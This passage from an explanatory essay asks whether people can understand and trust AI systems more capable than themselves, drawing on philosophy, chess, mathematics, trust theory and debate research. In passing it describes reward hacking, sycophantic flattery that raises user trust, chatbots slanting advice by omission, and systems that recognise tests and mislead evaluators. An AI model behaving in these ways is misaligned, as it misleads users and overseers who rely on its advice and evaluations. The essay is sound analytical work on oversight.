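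Carlsmith wants people to approach new kinds of mind, including AI, with some gentleness and not only with fear. His example is Craig Foster, the filmmaker of *My Octopus Teacher*, who visited a wild octopus every day until she would rest on his chest. Carlsmith also thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures. But he notes that Foster had little to fear from an octopus. Treadwell took the same approach to bears, which could kill him.

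Carlsmith points out two differences between AI systems and the bears. First, the bears did nothing to seem human, but developers train AI systems to do so, and he describes the systems as wearing human costumes. The systems may also have their own reasons to appear more attached to people than they are. Second, the bears didn't understand Treadwell, while a sufficiently advanced AI would know people better than their friends or therapists do. A person who felt that such a system understood her might be right, but she would be wrong to assume that it therefore cared about her, or that she understood it.

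### Humans who serve ants

Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that things might still go badly even if a far more intelligent being cared about people and sincerely did what they wanted. He assumes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story in seven short memoirs by those humans. Serving the ants here means doing what they would want in terms of their own concepts. He sets this condition because people also hope to tell AI what matters and keep some control over the result.

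In four of the memoirs, the humans stay mostly within what ants can grasp, and disease destroys the colonies. The first narrator devotedly builds bridges and spears anteaters, but he and his fellow humans have never studied anything else, so they don't know what to do when the ants begin to die. In the third memoir, the humans are allowed to study in their spare time. They identify a fungus as the cause, but they keep doing only their usual tasks. Conitzer suggests that this could happen if the ants had trained humans by demonstration, or had forbidden them to act on theories that ants can't understand.

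In the fourth memoir, humans are only allowed to provide information, much like proposed AI systems that would answer questions without acting in the world. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but never manage to explain infection. In the fifth, humans are allowed to act on their own theories as long as the ants would recognise each action. They lead infected ants away from the colony and keep others from following, but they are not allowed to use an antifungal treatment, and the fungus still spreads.

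The humans have more freedom in the other three memoirs. In the second, they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the ants to have more to kill. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans kill them. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system finds an unwanted way to score well. People could have foreseen the researchers' usual examples, but the ants had no concept of an anteater farm, so they couldn't have forbidden one in advance, and they don't know what is going on even afterwards.

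In the sixth memoir, humans treat the ants' way of life as sacred and may do anything to protect it except change it. They fill Mars with laboratories, start to deal with volcanoes and meteorites, and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, though the ants don't know what a planet is. The ants never leave Earth, because humans may not move them or alter an anthill. The ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different anthills, but the humans who serve them can't offer that.

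In the seventh, humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and they can't ask the ants. Conitzer isn't sure the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. The Council could give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting mainly on its own view of what is good for ants.

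If the ants restrict humans to actions that ants can understand, they lose most of the help that humans could give, but if they don't, they can't tell whether humans are helping them. Dog owners are in the humans' position. A dog can't agree to a vaccination, or even understand what it is for, so its owner decides. Most people would say that the dog is better off, but they are judging by human concepts. People who hope to direct AI don't want AI to judge what is good for them by its own concepts in the same way.

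Conitzer doesn't think his argument makes current alignment research pointless. Much of it may concern more modest systems, such as an AI that outdoes people in speed or engineering but understands the world less well in other respects. For an AI as far above people as people are above ants, he suggests that the alignment problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that solving it really well would require answers to all the problems of philosophy. For example, a superintelligent AI might discover moral facts and use them to fill in what people left out of their instructions, but only if such facts exist. But computer scientists often find decent solutions to problems they can't solve perfectly, and he hopes the same is possible here.

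The memoirs are most convincing about instructions that list particular tasks or permitted actions. Unlike ants, people can also state general aims. A patient can ask a doctor to cure whatever is wrong with her, without having heard of the disease or the drug, and judge the result by whether she gets better. Stating such an aim would have saved the ants from the fungus but not from the anteater farms, since it can be met in ways that nobody would have approved. People would still have to notice the farms and recognise them as a bad idea.

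### How people differ from gorillas and ants

Language is a large advantage, but it also exposes people to forms of influence that don't work on animals. A chatbot can change what a person believes about her situation, while a trapper has to work with the habits an animal already has.

Records and institutions are probably a more dependable advantage. A rat that survives a trap may avoid the next one, but it can't warn rats in other cities. People can compare cases, set up courts and regulators, and learn from victims they never met. Gorillas have never been able to take part in the human decisions that affect them. But this advantage depends on people being able to recognise what happened to them and keeping control of the records and institutions.

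People are also designing AI, whereas the gorilla's ancestors did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith's 2022 report makes the same point about chimpanzees and adds that people will be able to control many aspects of how they build and empower new agents. The nearest animal precedent is the dog, which people bred from wolves long before anyone knew about genes. Dog breeding shows that designers can get much of what they want from a process they don't understand, but also things they didn't want, such as pugs that struggle to breathe. But dog breeders were always more capable than their dogs, and a breeder who made a mistake could try again with the next litter. No species has deliberately designed another more capable than itself.

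Finally, AI systems learn from human writing. Humans can only watch ants to learn what they prefer, but an AI can read what people have written about what they want and why they disagree. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell expected this record to help machines learn enough about human values not to threaten people. But the people who wrote that text had goals, and he later told CNN (2023) that a system trained to imitate them would naturally end up with similar kinds of goals. Those would presumably include some that people pursue at each other's expense.

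The same training gives AI a far better starting model of people than any trapper had of his prey. It also gives people and AI a much larger shared vocabulary than the one people share with honeyguides, so people can ask an AI system what it is doing and understand many of the answers. But that vocabulary covers only what people have found words for, and a system that keeps learning after it has read everything people have written may form concepts of its own.

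## Is there a ceiling on what a less capable mind can understand of a more capable one?

If an AI system forms concepts that no person has, people might learn them from it, as students learn calculus, or they might never be able to grasp some of them, as a dog can't grasp calculus. Philosophers argued about such limits long before anyone raised the question about AI. They often argue about different things, because understanding someone can mean sharing their experience, predicting what they will do or following their reasons, and a limit on one of these needn't limit the others.

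### Bats and lions

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is about the limits on understanding another creature's experience. Many bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, but Nagel argues that this only tells her what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. It doesn't tell her what it is like for the bat, because she has only her own experience to build on. He argues that studying the bat's brain wouldn't help either, because an experience depends on a point of view and science describes things in terms that don't.

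This limit is real, but it has little to do with ability, since people cannot imagine a bat's experience even though bats are less intelligent. Nagel adds that Martians might be just as unable to imagine human experience. The barrier comes from differences between minds and works in both directions. A superintelligent AI would know as little about how a tenant's fear feels as the tenant knows about the AI's inner life, if it has one. This gives the tenant little protection, because a chatbot can predict what frightened people do without knowing what fear feels like.

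Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. He hardly argues for it. On a common reading, words get their meaning from activities that speakers share, such as promising, buying and consoling, and a lion's life is so different from ours that even its grammatical sentences would make no sense to us. In the same passage, Wittgenstein notes that a traveller can master the language of a strange country and still not understand the people.

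The remark is probably too strong even for lions. They get hungry and protect their young, so if one said "I'm hungry", anybody nearby would understand well enough. A chatbot is more like the reverse of the lion, because it uses human words without living a human life. When it tells the tenant that it knows how draining a dispute can be, she may wrongly assume that it means what a friend would mean. So she is more likely to overestimate how well she understands it than to find it baffling.

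### Thoughts a brain cannot form

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn described a mind as *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce a grasp of it. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, people can grasp some things that monkeys can't, and McGinn saw no reason for the series to end with us. He argued that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, although the explanation involves no magic and a different kind of mind might find it easy. A very capable AI might have thoughts that human brains can't form, just as Conitzer's ants never grasped infection no matter how the humans explained it.

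Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey isn't even puzzled about electrons, because it can't understand the question any more than the answer. People can ask how brains produce consciousness, which weakens the analogy with monkeys, but they still might not be able to understand the answer. There may also be questions that people don't know to ask, as is true of the weaker side in Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding.

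The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies the idea of a ceiling to AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that advanced AI systems won't be able to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people won't understand some of the explanations the systems can give. He states the first claim more exactly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he says that for certain decisions, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. For example, a large model's answer depends on billions of numbers. A full list of them would be accurate, but nobody could understand it. Any summary would leave out information that may have determined the answer.

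Yampolskiy supports the second claim partly with the *pigeonhole principle*. If there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share a hole. Suppose a mind consists of 10 on-off switches and so has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. It tries to represent a machine with 20 switches, which has 1,048,576 states. On average, each state of the mind has to stand for 1,024 states of the machine, so the mind can't tell them all apart. A human brain also has a finite number of states, and some possible machines have more.

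The pigeonhole argument is sound, but it only rules out complete understanding, which people don't have of each other either. An engineer can understand the gas in a cylinder from its pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules. Brunnermeier's definition allows for this, since it only requires that extra detail wouldn't change the answers by more than a set tolerance. How much an AI's users can safely ignore depends on whether the details average out, as they do in a gas, or whether one small detail can reverse a decision. Counting states doesn't show which is the case, so the pigeonhole principle isn't enough to support Bill Hibbard's warning, quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, that people won't be able to sort out conflicts between an AI's interests and their own.

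### Predicting a better chess player

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, pointed out in 2008 that he couldn't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, who had recently retired as the world's top chess player. If he could, he could play those moves himself and would be as good as Kasparov. But he could predict with great confidence that Kasparov would beat him. People usually predict a result by working through the steps, such as following a ball's path to see where it will land. When they face a much better player, they can predict the result even though they can predict hardly any of the moves that lead to it.

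Chess ratings put a number on this. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.91. A spectator who knows only the two ratings can make this forecast without knowing how the knight moves.

Some of the weaker side's ignorance is unavoidable, because nobody can be much worse than an opponent at a game and also foresee each of the opponent's moves. Yudkowsky can still forecast that Kasparov will win, but only because he knows Kasparov wants to. If someone had paid Kasparov to lose, his skill would have made a loss likely. An AI system's aim is often in doubt, and a user who is wrong about it will confidently predict the wrong outcome. Even a correct forecast doesn't help the loser avoid the outcome.

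The limit applies only to prediction. After the game, a champion can explain the moves, and a decent club player will follow many of them. So Yudkowsky's point is compatible with a less capable mind understanding a great deal, as long as somebody explains it.

### Two machines that predict each other

In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the exact present state of the universe and could calculate its whole future. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) showed that this is impossible in a limited sense, even in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness, because anything that makes predictions is part of the universe it is predicting. The result holds whatever the laws of physics are. It resembles Alan Turing's *halting theorem*, by which no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

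Wolpert's *inference device* has a setup, which can include a question, and gives a yes-or-no answer. One device *strongly infers* another if, for any setup of the second and any question about the second's answer, the first can be set up in a way that guarantees that the second has that setup and that the first answers the question correctly. The first can therefore stand in for the second, much as a general-purpose computer can run any program. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the theorem that no two devices can strongly infer each other.

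A simpler case shows what goes wrong. Two predictors, A and B, give answers a and b, each +1 for yes or −1 for no. Someone asks A, "Will B say yes?" and asks B, "Will A say no?" A is right when a = b, and B is right when b = −a. Because each answer is +1 or −1, exactly one predictor is right every time, and their success rates on this pair of questions always add up to 100%. This is matching pennies again, with A trying to match and B trying not to.

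Wolpert's theorem rules out perfect mutual prediction, in which each of two devices can answer every question about the other without error. It allows one device to predict the other perfectly. It also allows each to be right about nearly everything that matters in practice, such as whether a chatbot will recommend a letter before a claim, and it doesn't prevent either from following the other's reasons. The theorem doesn't depend on a difference in ability. It applies equally to two geniuses or two copies of the same machine, so it can't show that the less capable of two minds faces a ceiling on what it can understand of the other.

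### Could a mind be wholly untranslatable?

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues against the idea that two minds could have completely different concepts. Davidson asks what would justify calling a creature's noises a language if nobody could ever translate them. To treat noises as statements, an interpreter has to work out at the same time what the speaker means and what he believes. She can only start by assuming that most of his beliefs are true by her own standards.

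In Davidson's example, a man and a woman are watching boats, and he calls a ketch a yawl. She may conclude that he uses the word differently or misjudged where the mast was. She can consider these explanations only because they agree about almost everything else, including that there is a boat with a mast. If they agreed about nothing, she would have no reason to think he was saying anything. Saying that the alien scheme "organises" the world differently doesn't avoid this problem, because organising a cupboard means arranging the things in it, and if two schemes arrange the same things, there is something to translate.

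Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They can't understand general relativity, but it is still true. One of them could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that the idea of truths beyond their concepts makes no sense. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument to prove that humans can understand everything.

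But Davidson's point about overlap still holds, because the imagined nine-year-olds and ordinary adults would share most of their beliefs about food, weather and promises.

AI systems that learn from human writing have this overlap from the start. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a harder test because it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. People and AlphaZero had apparently arrived at some of the same ideas by playing the same game. Chess has fixed rules and a single aim, so there is probably less overlap elsewhere. But a wholly alien AI now looks improbable, and what matters is how large and important the untranslatable part is, which Davidson's argument can't settle.

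### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares this to computing. With enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, so a home computer from the 1980s could in principle run a current AI model, though extremely slowly. Deutsch thinks people's ability to explain things is universal in the same way, with no higher level to reach. A superintelligent AI would be faster and have more memory, but people can use computers to increase their own speed and memory.

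The history of science gives him some support. People have worked out how stars burn and how genes copy themselves using brains that evolved among hunters and gatherers, so McGinn can't infer that a mind is closed just from its humble origins. But this record includes only what people have managed to understand, so anything permanently beyond them would be missing from it.

The comparison with computers also has a gap, because carrying out a calculation isn't the same as understanding it. Llama 3.1 70B, the model on which Binz and colleagues built Centaur, needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or part of a word. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would take about 4,400 years, and she would still have no better idea of why the model produced that word. Universal computation guarantees that she can follow every step. It doesn't guarantee that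 she could find an explanation that makes sense of the steps, though that is a reasonable conjecture.

### Impossible, or just too long?

Even if Deutsch is right, people may lack the time to understand the explanation. A tenant who has to answer her landlord by Friday can't use one that takes 500 years to read.

Computer scientists are used to this difference between what is possible in principle and in practice, and a result from October 2026 illustrates it. The *3-SAT* problem gives a list of conditions on n switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on", and asks whether some setting meets them all. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was that even the best method needs time that grows like 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. According to the summary in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines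 in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026), time of about 2^(n/√log n) is enough, up to a constant factor in the exponent, when the number of conditions is proportional to n.

For very large n, that is a great improvement. But *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, and the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The discovery is a theoretical advance that has not yet given anyone a faster way to solve a real problem.

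Impossibility results can be just as remote from practice. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, yet programmers usually know whether their own will. So neither Wolpert's impossibility theorem nor Deutsch's universality shows whether people will understand AI in ordinary life.

Yampolskiy and Deutsch disagree about whether anything besides time and memory limits what a mind can understand. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a passage in which Yampolskiy suggests measuring an algorithm by the least intelligence anyone needs to design or understand it. He believes this measure would be independent of the usual ones. If so, there would be some ideas that people could never understand, however long they studied. But an observer can't distinguish someone who needs more time from someone who will never understand, because neither has understood so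 far.

Some apparent ceilings have also turned out to be problems of notation. Multiplying large numbers is hard in Roman numerals, but children can do it in the decimal system. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and a good symbol or intermediate step lets them treat a complicated idea as a single item. Teachers can use this to extend what a student can understand, and researchers have tried it with an AI system as the teacher.

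### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before each move. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) and along worse ones (z⁻). They then searched for a list of weights v such that

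v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a v marks something that is consistently more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternatives. The researchers also ran the search with the inequality reversed, to find things AlphaZero avoids. They favoured lists with few large weights, so that each would capture one idea. To find difficult ideas, they used positions where a late version of AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker one.

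Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving a given concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

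The four pupils in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

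| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the successes, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, and planned to bring it back to that square afterwards. The pawn move exposed Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the failures, which involved giving up material for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's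 move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new one afterwards.

The gains are encouraging, but the experiment had only four players and no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

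The researchers kept only ideas that they could teach to another program, and they looked only for ideas that a simple weighted sum could capture. The experiment shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas are within human reach, but it can't show that most are. Schut and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term *zone of proximal development* for what a learner can do with help but not alone. The pupils were among the top 0.004% of ranked players, and an average club player might get nothing from the same puzzles, so any ceiling is likely to differ a great deal between people.

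The pupils didn't gain AlphaZero's ability to calculate either. According to the preprint, computing capacity can't be passed on, although ideas found with it can. The preprint also traces some of AlphaZero's habits to how it learned. AlphaZero will take a slow win where a person would simplify the game, apparently because its training never rewarded finishing sooner. Understanding these habits takes much less effort than learning to see the game as AlphaZero does, and it may be more useful to someone who only needs to know how a system tends to behave.

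### Words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts without having names for them, and the researchers could describe them only roughly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words, or *neologisms*, both for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that people want machines to learn. Been Kim also worked on the chess study.

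They argue that a good word has the right amount of detail. A complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to use, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to help predict much. Developers who have only the full list are a little like the scientist in one of Wolpert's examples, who has a video of a falling tree but can't decrypt it. A word can also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

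New words would also discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same caution could help the tenant, whose chatbot may call an offer "reasonable" by a standard that only partly matches hers.

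As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people could use it in a prompt and see the result. These concepts are modest, and the first two were already human ones.

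The paper's title overstates its argument. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, if the description can be long and clumsy. That makes the problem one of time and memory, which fits Deutsch's view better than McGinn's. They also say that a word only lets people refer to a concept, and that learning what it means is a separate task. But they expect the gap to widen as machines become superhuman at more things. They don't think a complete map of a network's parts would close it, since biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still don't properly understand the worm.

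Whether people understand AlphaGo's move 37 depends on what counts as understanding. Brunnermeier treats the gap in understanding as closed because commentators worked out why the move was good. Hewitt and colleagues write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind it. Both may be right, since people can explain the move but may lack the concept they would need to find others like it.

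### A proof and the mind that found it

Mathematics in late 2026 offers a larger test, because AI systems have found proofs that people had sought for decades. Researchers quickly built on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In the same month, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* adapted the method to count how many settings meet exactly one of the conditions, exactly two, and so on. It also pointed out that this refutes a second hypothesis, which neither company's paper mentions. Adapting a proof requires seeing which parts are essential to the result, so it is better evidence of understanding than checking each line.

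Other researchers soon built on the result. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed how to rescue many conclusions that had relied on the hypothesis by replacing it with a weaker one from 1990. The weaker hypothesis still rules out much faster algorithms for 3-SAT, and the AI proofs do not refute it. Strassle extended the discovery from 3-SAT to a much wider class of computations and proved that future improvements would carry over too. Researchers now often work with AI, so it is hard to say how much of this they understood unaided, but the result was clearly not beyond their understanding.

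Understanding sometimes comes more slowly. Henry Yuen proved part of a result about quantum games in 2016, and an OpenAI system later completed it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the new proof is correct, partly because a computer-checked version reportedly exists, but expects to need time to digest it. He also found that it starts where his own paper stopped. In *Even more on AI and math*, a mathematician describes a worse experience with an AI solution to one of his open problems. The proof gave little intuition, and he thought proving the result himself would be easier than working through it. He felt most human mathematicians would have given up on such a complicated approach and looked for something simpler.

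These accounts suggest that the AI's advantage was mostly stamina. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto makes a similar point in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, about an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős on distances between points. He says AI systems can work through difficult territory for longer without being overwhelmed. That proof used existing mathematical tools. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems, since a problem's reputation can discourage people from trying it. In its prompt for one successful proof, OpenAI told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents.

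So far, the evidence from mathematics supports the view that the gap is mainly one of time and memory. But this is a favourable case, because the systems learned from human mathematics and people asked them for proofs that people or proof-checking software could follow. A system that developed its own mathematics for its own use might be much harder to learn from.

Understanding a proof also reveals little about whatever produced it. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he would have preferred a human to refute it. He said that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking that led to the solution, and that this thinking is often more valuable than the solution.

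People don't always manage this either. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas that others spent decades proving, and he said a goddess had shown him some of them in dreams. His colleagues could understand the formulas without understanding how he found them. But they had no reason to worry about what he would do next, and a proved formula doesn't change. The tenant's chatbot will send another message tomorrow, and it may change its approach depending on how she replies to this one. Even if she understands every step of its advice about her deposit, she may not know why it gave that advice rather than some other, or what it will recommend when the landlord makes a new offer.

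Impagliazzo said that access to the AI model is the closest researchers can get to the missing thought process. With access, they could give the model related problems, change the details and see where its methods fail. They could also ask it how it found the proof, but models are often wrong about their own behaviour, and even a fluent answer might itself need explaining.

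## On what grounds could people trust an AI they do not fully understand?

People often trust someone whose reasoning they can't follow. Few patients, for example, could say why their surgeon cut where she did. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier asks when such trust is sensible and when it is morally sound. She thinks philosophers have considered little except trust between adults of about equal power, who can make contracts with each other, so she gives a central place to an infant's trust in his parents.

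### Baier's test

Baier argues that infants must have some innate trust, because a newborn who refused milk for fear of poison would not survive. As a child grows up, he gets a better reason to trust his parents, which is that his health and happiness matter to them too, so they would hurt themselves by hurting him.

For Baier, trusting someone means letting them look after something you care about, with some discretion over how they do it. They need that discretion to be of much help, but it also lets them pass off harm as an honest attempt to help. A chatbot has a great deal of discretion because it selects which facts to mention and how much weight to give them. If the tenant later regrets settling, she can't easily tell whether the chatbot's advice was slanted or just mistaken.

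Baier judges a trust relationship by what each side relies on in the other, and whether that would survive if the other knew about it. Her example is an old-fashioned husband who leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. If he relies on her love for them, she can learn this without loving them any less, but if he relies on her fear of poverty, learning this gives her a reason to look for a way out. If she is ignoring his wishes and relies on his not noticing, he will start to notice once he learns this. The relationship is morally bad to the extent that it depends on things that such knowledge would weaken, like her fear or his failure to notice.

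Suppose the company behind the tenant's chatbot relies on her returning because its advice recovers her money. She could read this in the company's annual report and keep using the chatbot. But if the company relies on her dread of hearings to make her settle, or on her not knowing that a landlords' association funds it, telling her would undermine that influence. The test distinguishes persuasion from manipulation fairly well here, and it avoids the question of whether software has intentions because it concerns only what the influence depends on.

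Developers who test an AI system often rely on its not knowing that it is being tested, and their results lose much of their value if it works this out. On Baier's account that is an awkward basis for trust, though she allows that fear and ignorance are sometimes acceptable. People trust their neighbours not to rob them partly because the neighbours fear the police, and nobody minds if everyone knows this. Testing an AI may be more like policing than marriage, but then people are relying mainly on supervision.

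Baier offers the test tentatively and names some of its weaknesses. It assumes that people resent exploitation once they see it, but some don't, like the few participants in Shi and colleagues' study who preferred a manipulative reply. It also applies to two parties at a time, but the tenant's chatbot may involve a developer, an advertiser and a landlord. The tenant can't easily apply the test herself, because she hasn't been able to find out what she would need to know. It is more useful to a designer or regulator, who can investigate what a system's influence depends on and whether that influence would still work if users knew.

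### Why feeling trust is a poor guide

Research on *sycophancy* suggests that people's sense of whether a chatbot deserves their trust can mislead them. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

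The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a flattering version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as the commercial models did, and the others used one that agreed less readily. Afterwards, people who had used the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

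So the quality that distorted people's judgement also raised their trust, possibly because the flattering model mentioned the other person less and users heard mostly their own side. The conflicts were fairly minor, the study measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised, and companies have changed their models since. But companies still have an incentive to build flattering models, because they use people's ratings in training. A chatbot that calls the landlord a crook will seem loyal to the tenant, even if she would have done better to phone him. Flattery probably also fails Baier's test, since praise means less to someone who knows that the chatbot praises nearly everyone.

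### Checking a stronger mind

People who can check an AI's answer don't need to know whether the AI is loyal. If a chatbot says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, although finding them takes longer.

A weak checker can even test claims that he has no way of seeing for himself. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls really are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is

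(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

If she manages it, he can be almost certain that the balls differ, though he still can't see the difference. The test works no matter how well she can read him, because his choice depends on the coin toss and he keeps the result hidden.

Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can use one to verify answers to a very large class of problems, most of which the checker probably couldn't solve alone. The guarantee covers only precisely stated problems, so it doesn't extend to questions like "Should I settle?"

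In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed *debate* as a way to extend the idea to harder questions. Two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and each tries to expose the other's errors. Suppose one system says that 1,024 receipts add up to £61,300, and the judge has time to look at only one receipt. The opponent asks for separate totals for the first 512 receipts and the last 512. If the grand total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong half and asks for it to be split again. After ten splits, a single receipt is left, and the judge can compare it with the amount the first system gave, without having to add up all the receipts.

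Debate has had some success in experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge hadn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them draft several versions of an argument and submit the most convincing one. This is encouraging given how persuasive AI has become. Arguing well for the truth seems to be easier when an opponent can point out mistakes.

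Another study from that year, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that debate helped judges who lacked information, such as the text of a story. The results were mixed when judges had the same information as the debaters but reasoned less well. Both studies used models that are now old, but the distinction probably still matters, because a debate can more easily make up for missing information than for weaker reasoning or missing concepts.

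In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another problem: an argument can be so long and tangled that an honest debater is sure it contains a mistake but can't say where. The dishonest debater may not know either. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2025 that a modified form of debate avoids this problem, but only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on very small changes in the debaters' estimates.

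### Why motives are harder to check

Suppose the claim is "This chatbot isn't steering you towards a settlement." The user has no record, such as a receipt, to check it against. Each sentence of the chatbot's advice may be true, but the advice may still be slanted by what it leaves out. A second chatbot could point out the omission, but it might have the same training or the same owner.

A claim about motive also covers what a system would do in circumstances that haven't come up yet. Testers can create some of these circumstances, but a system that recognises the test may mislead them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, writes in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that there are no settled ways yet to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is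 hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

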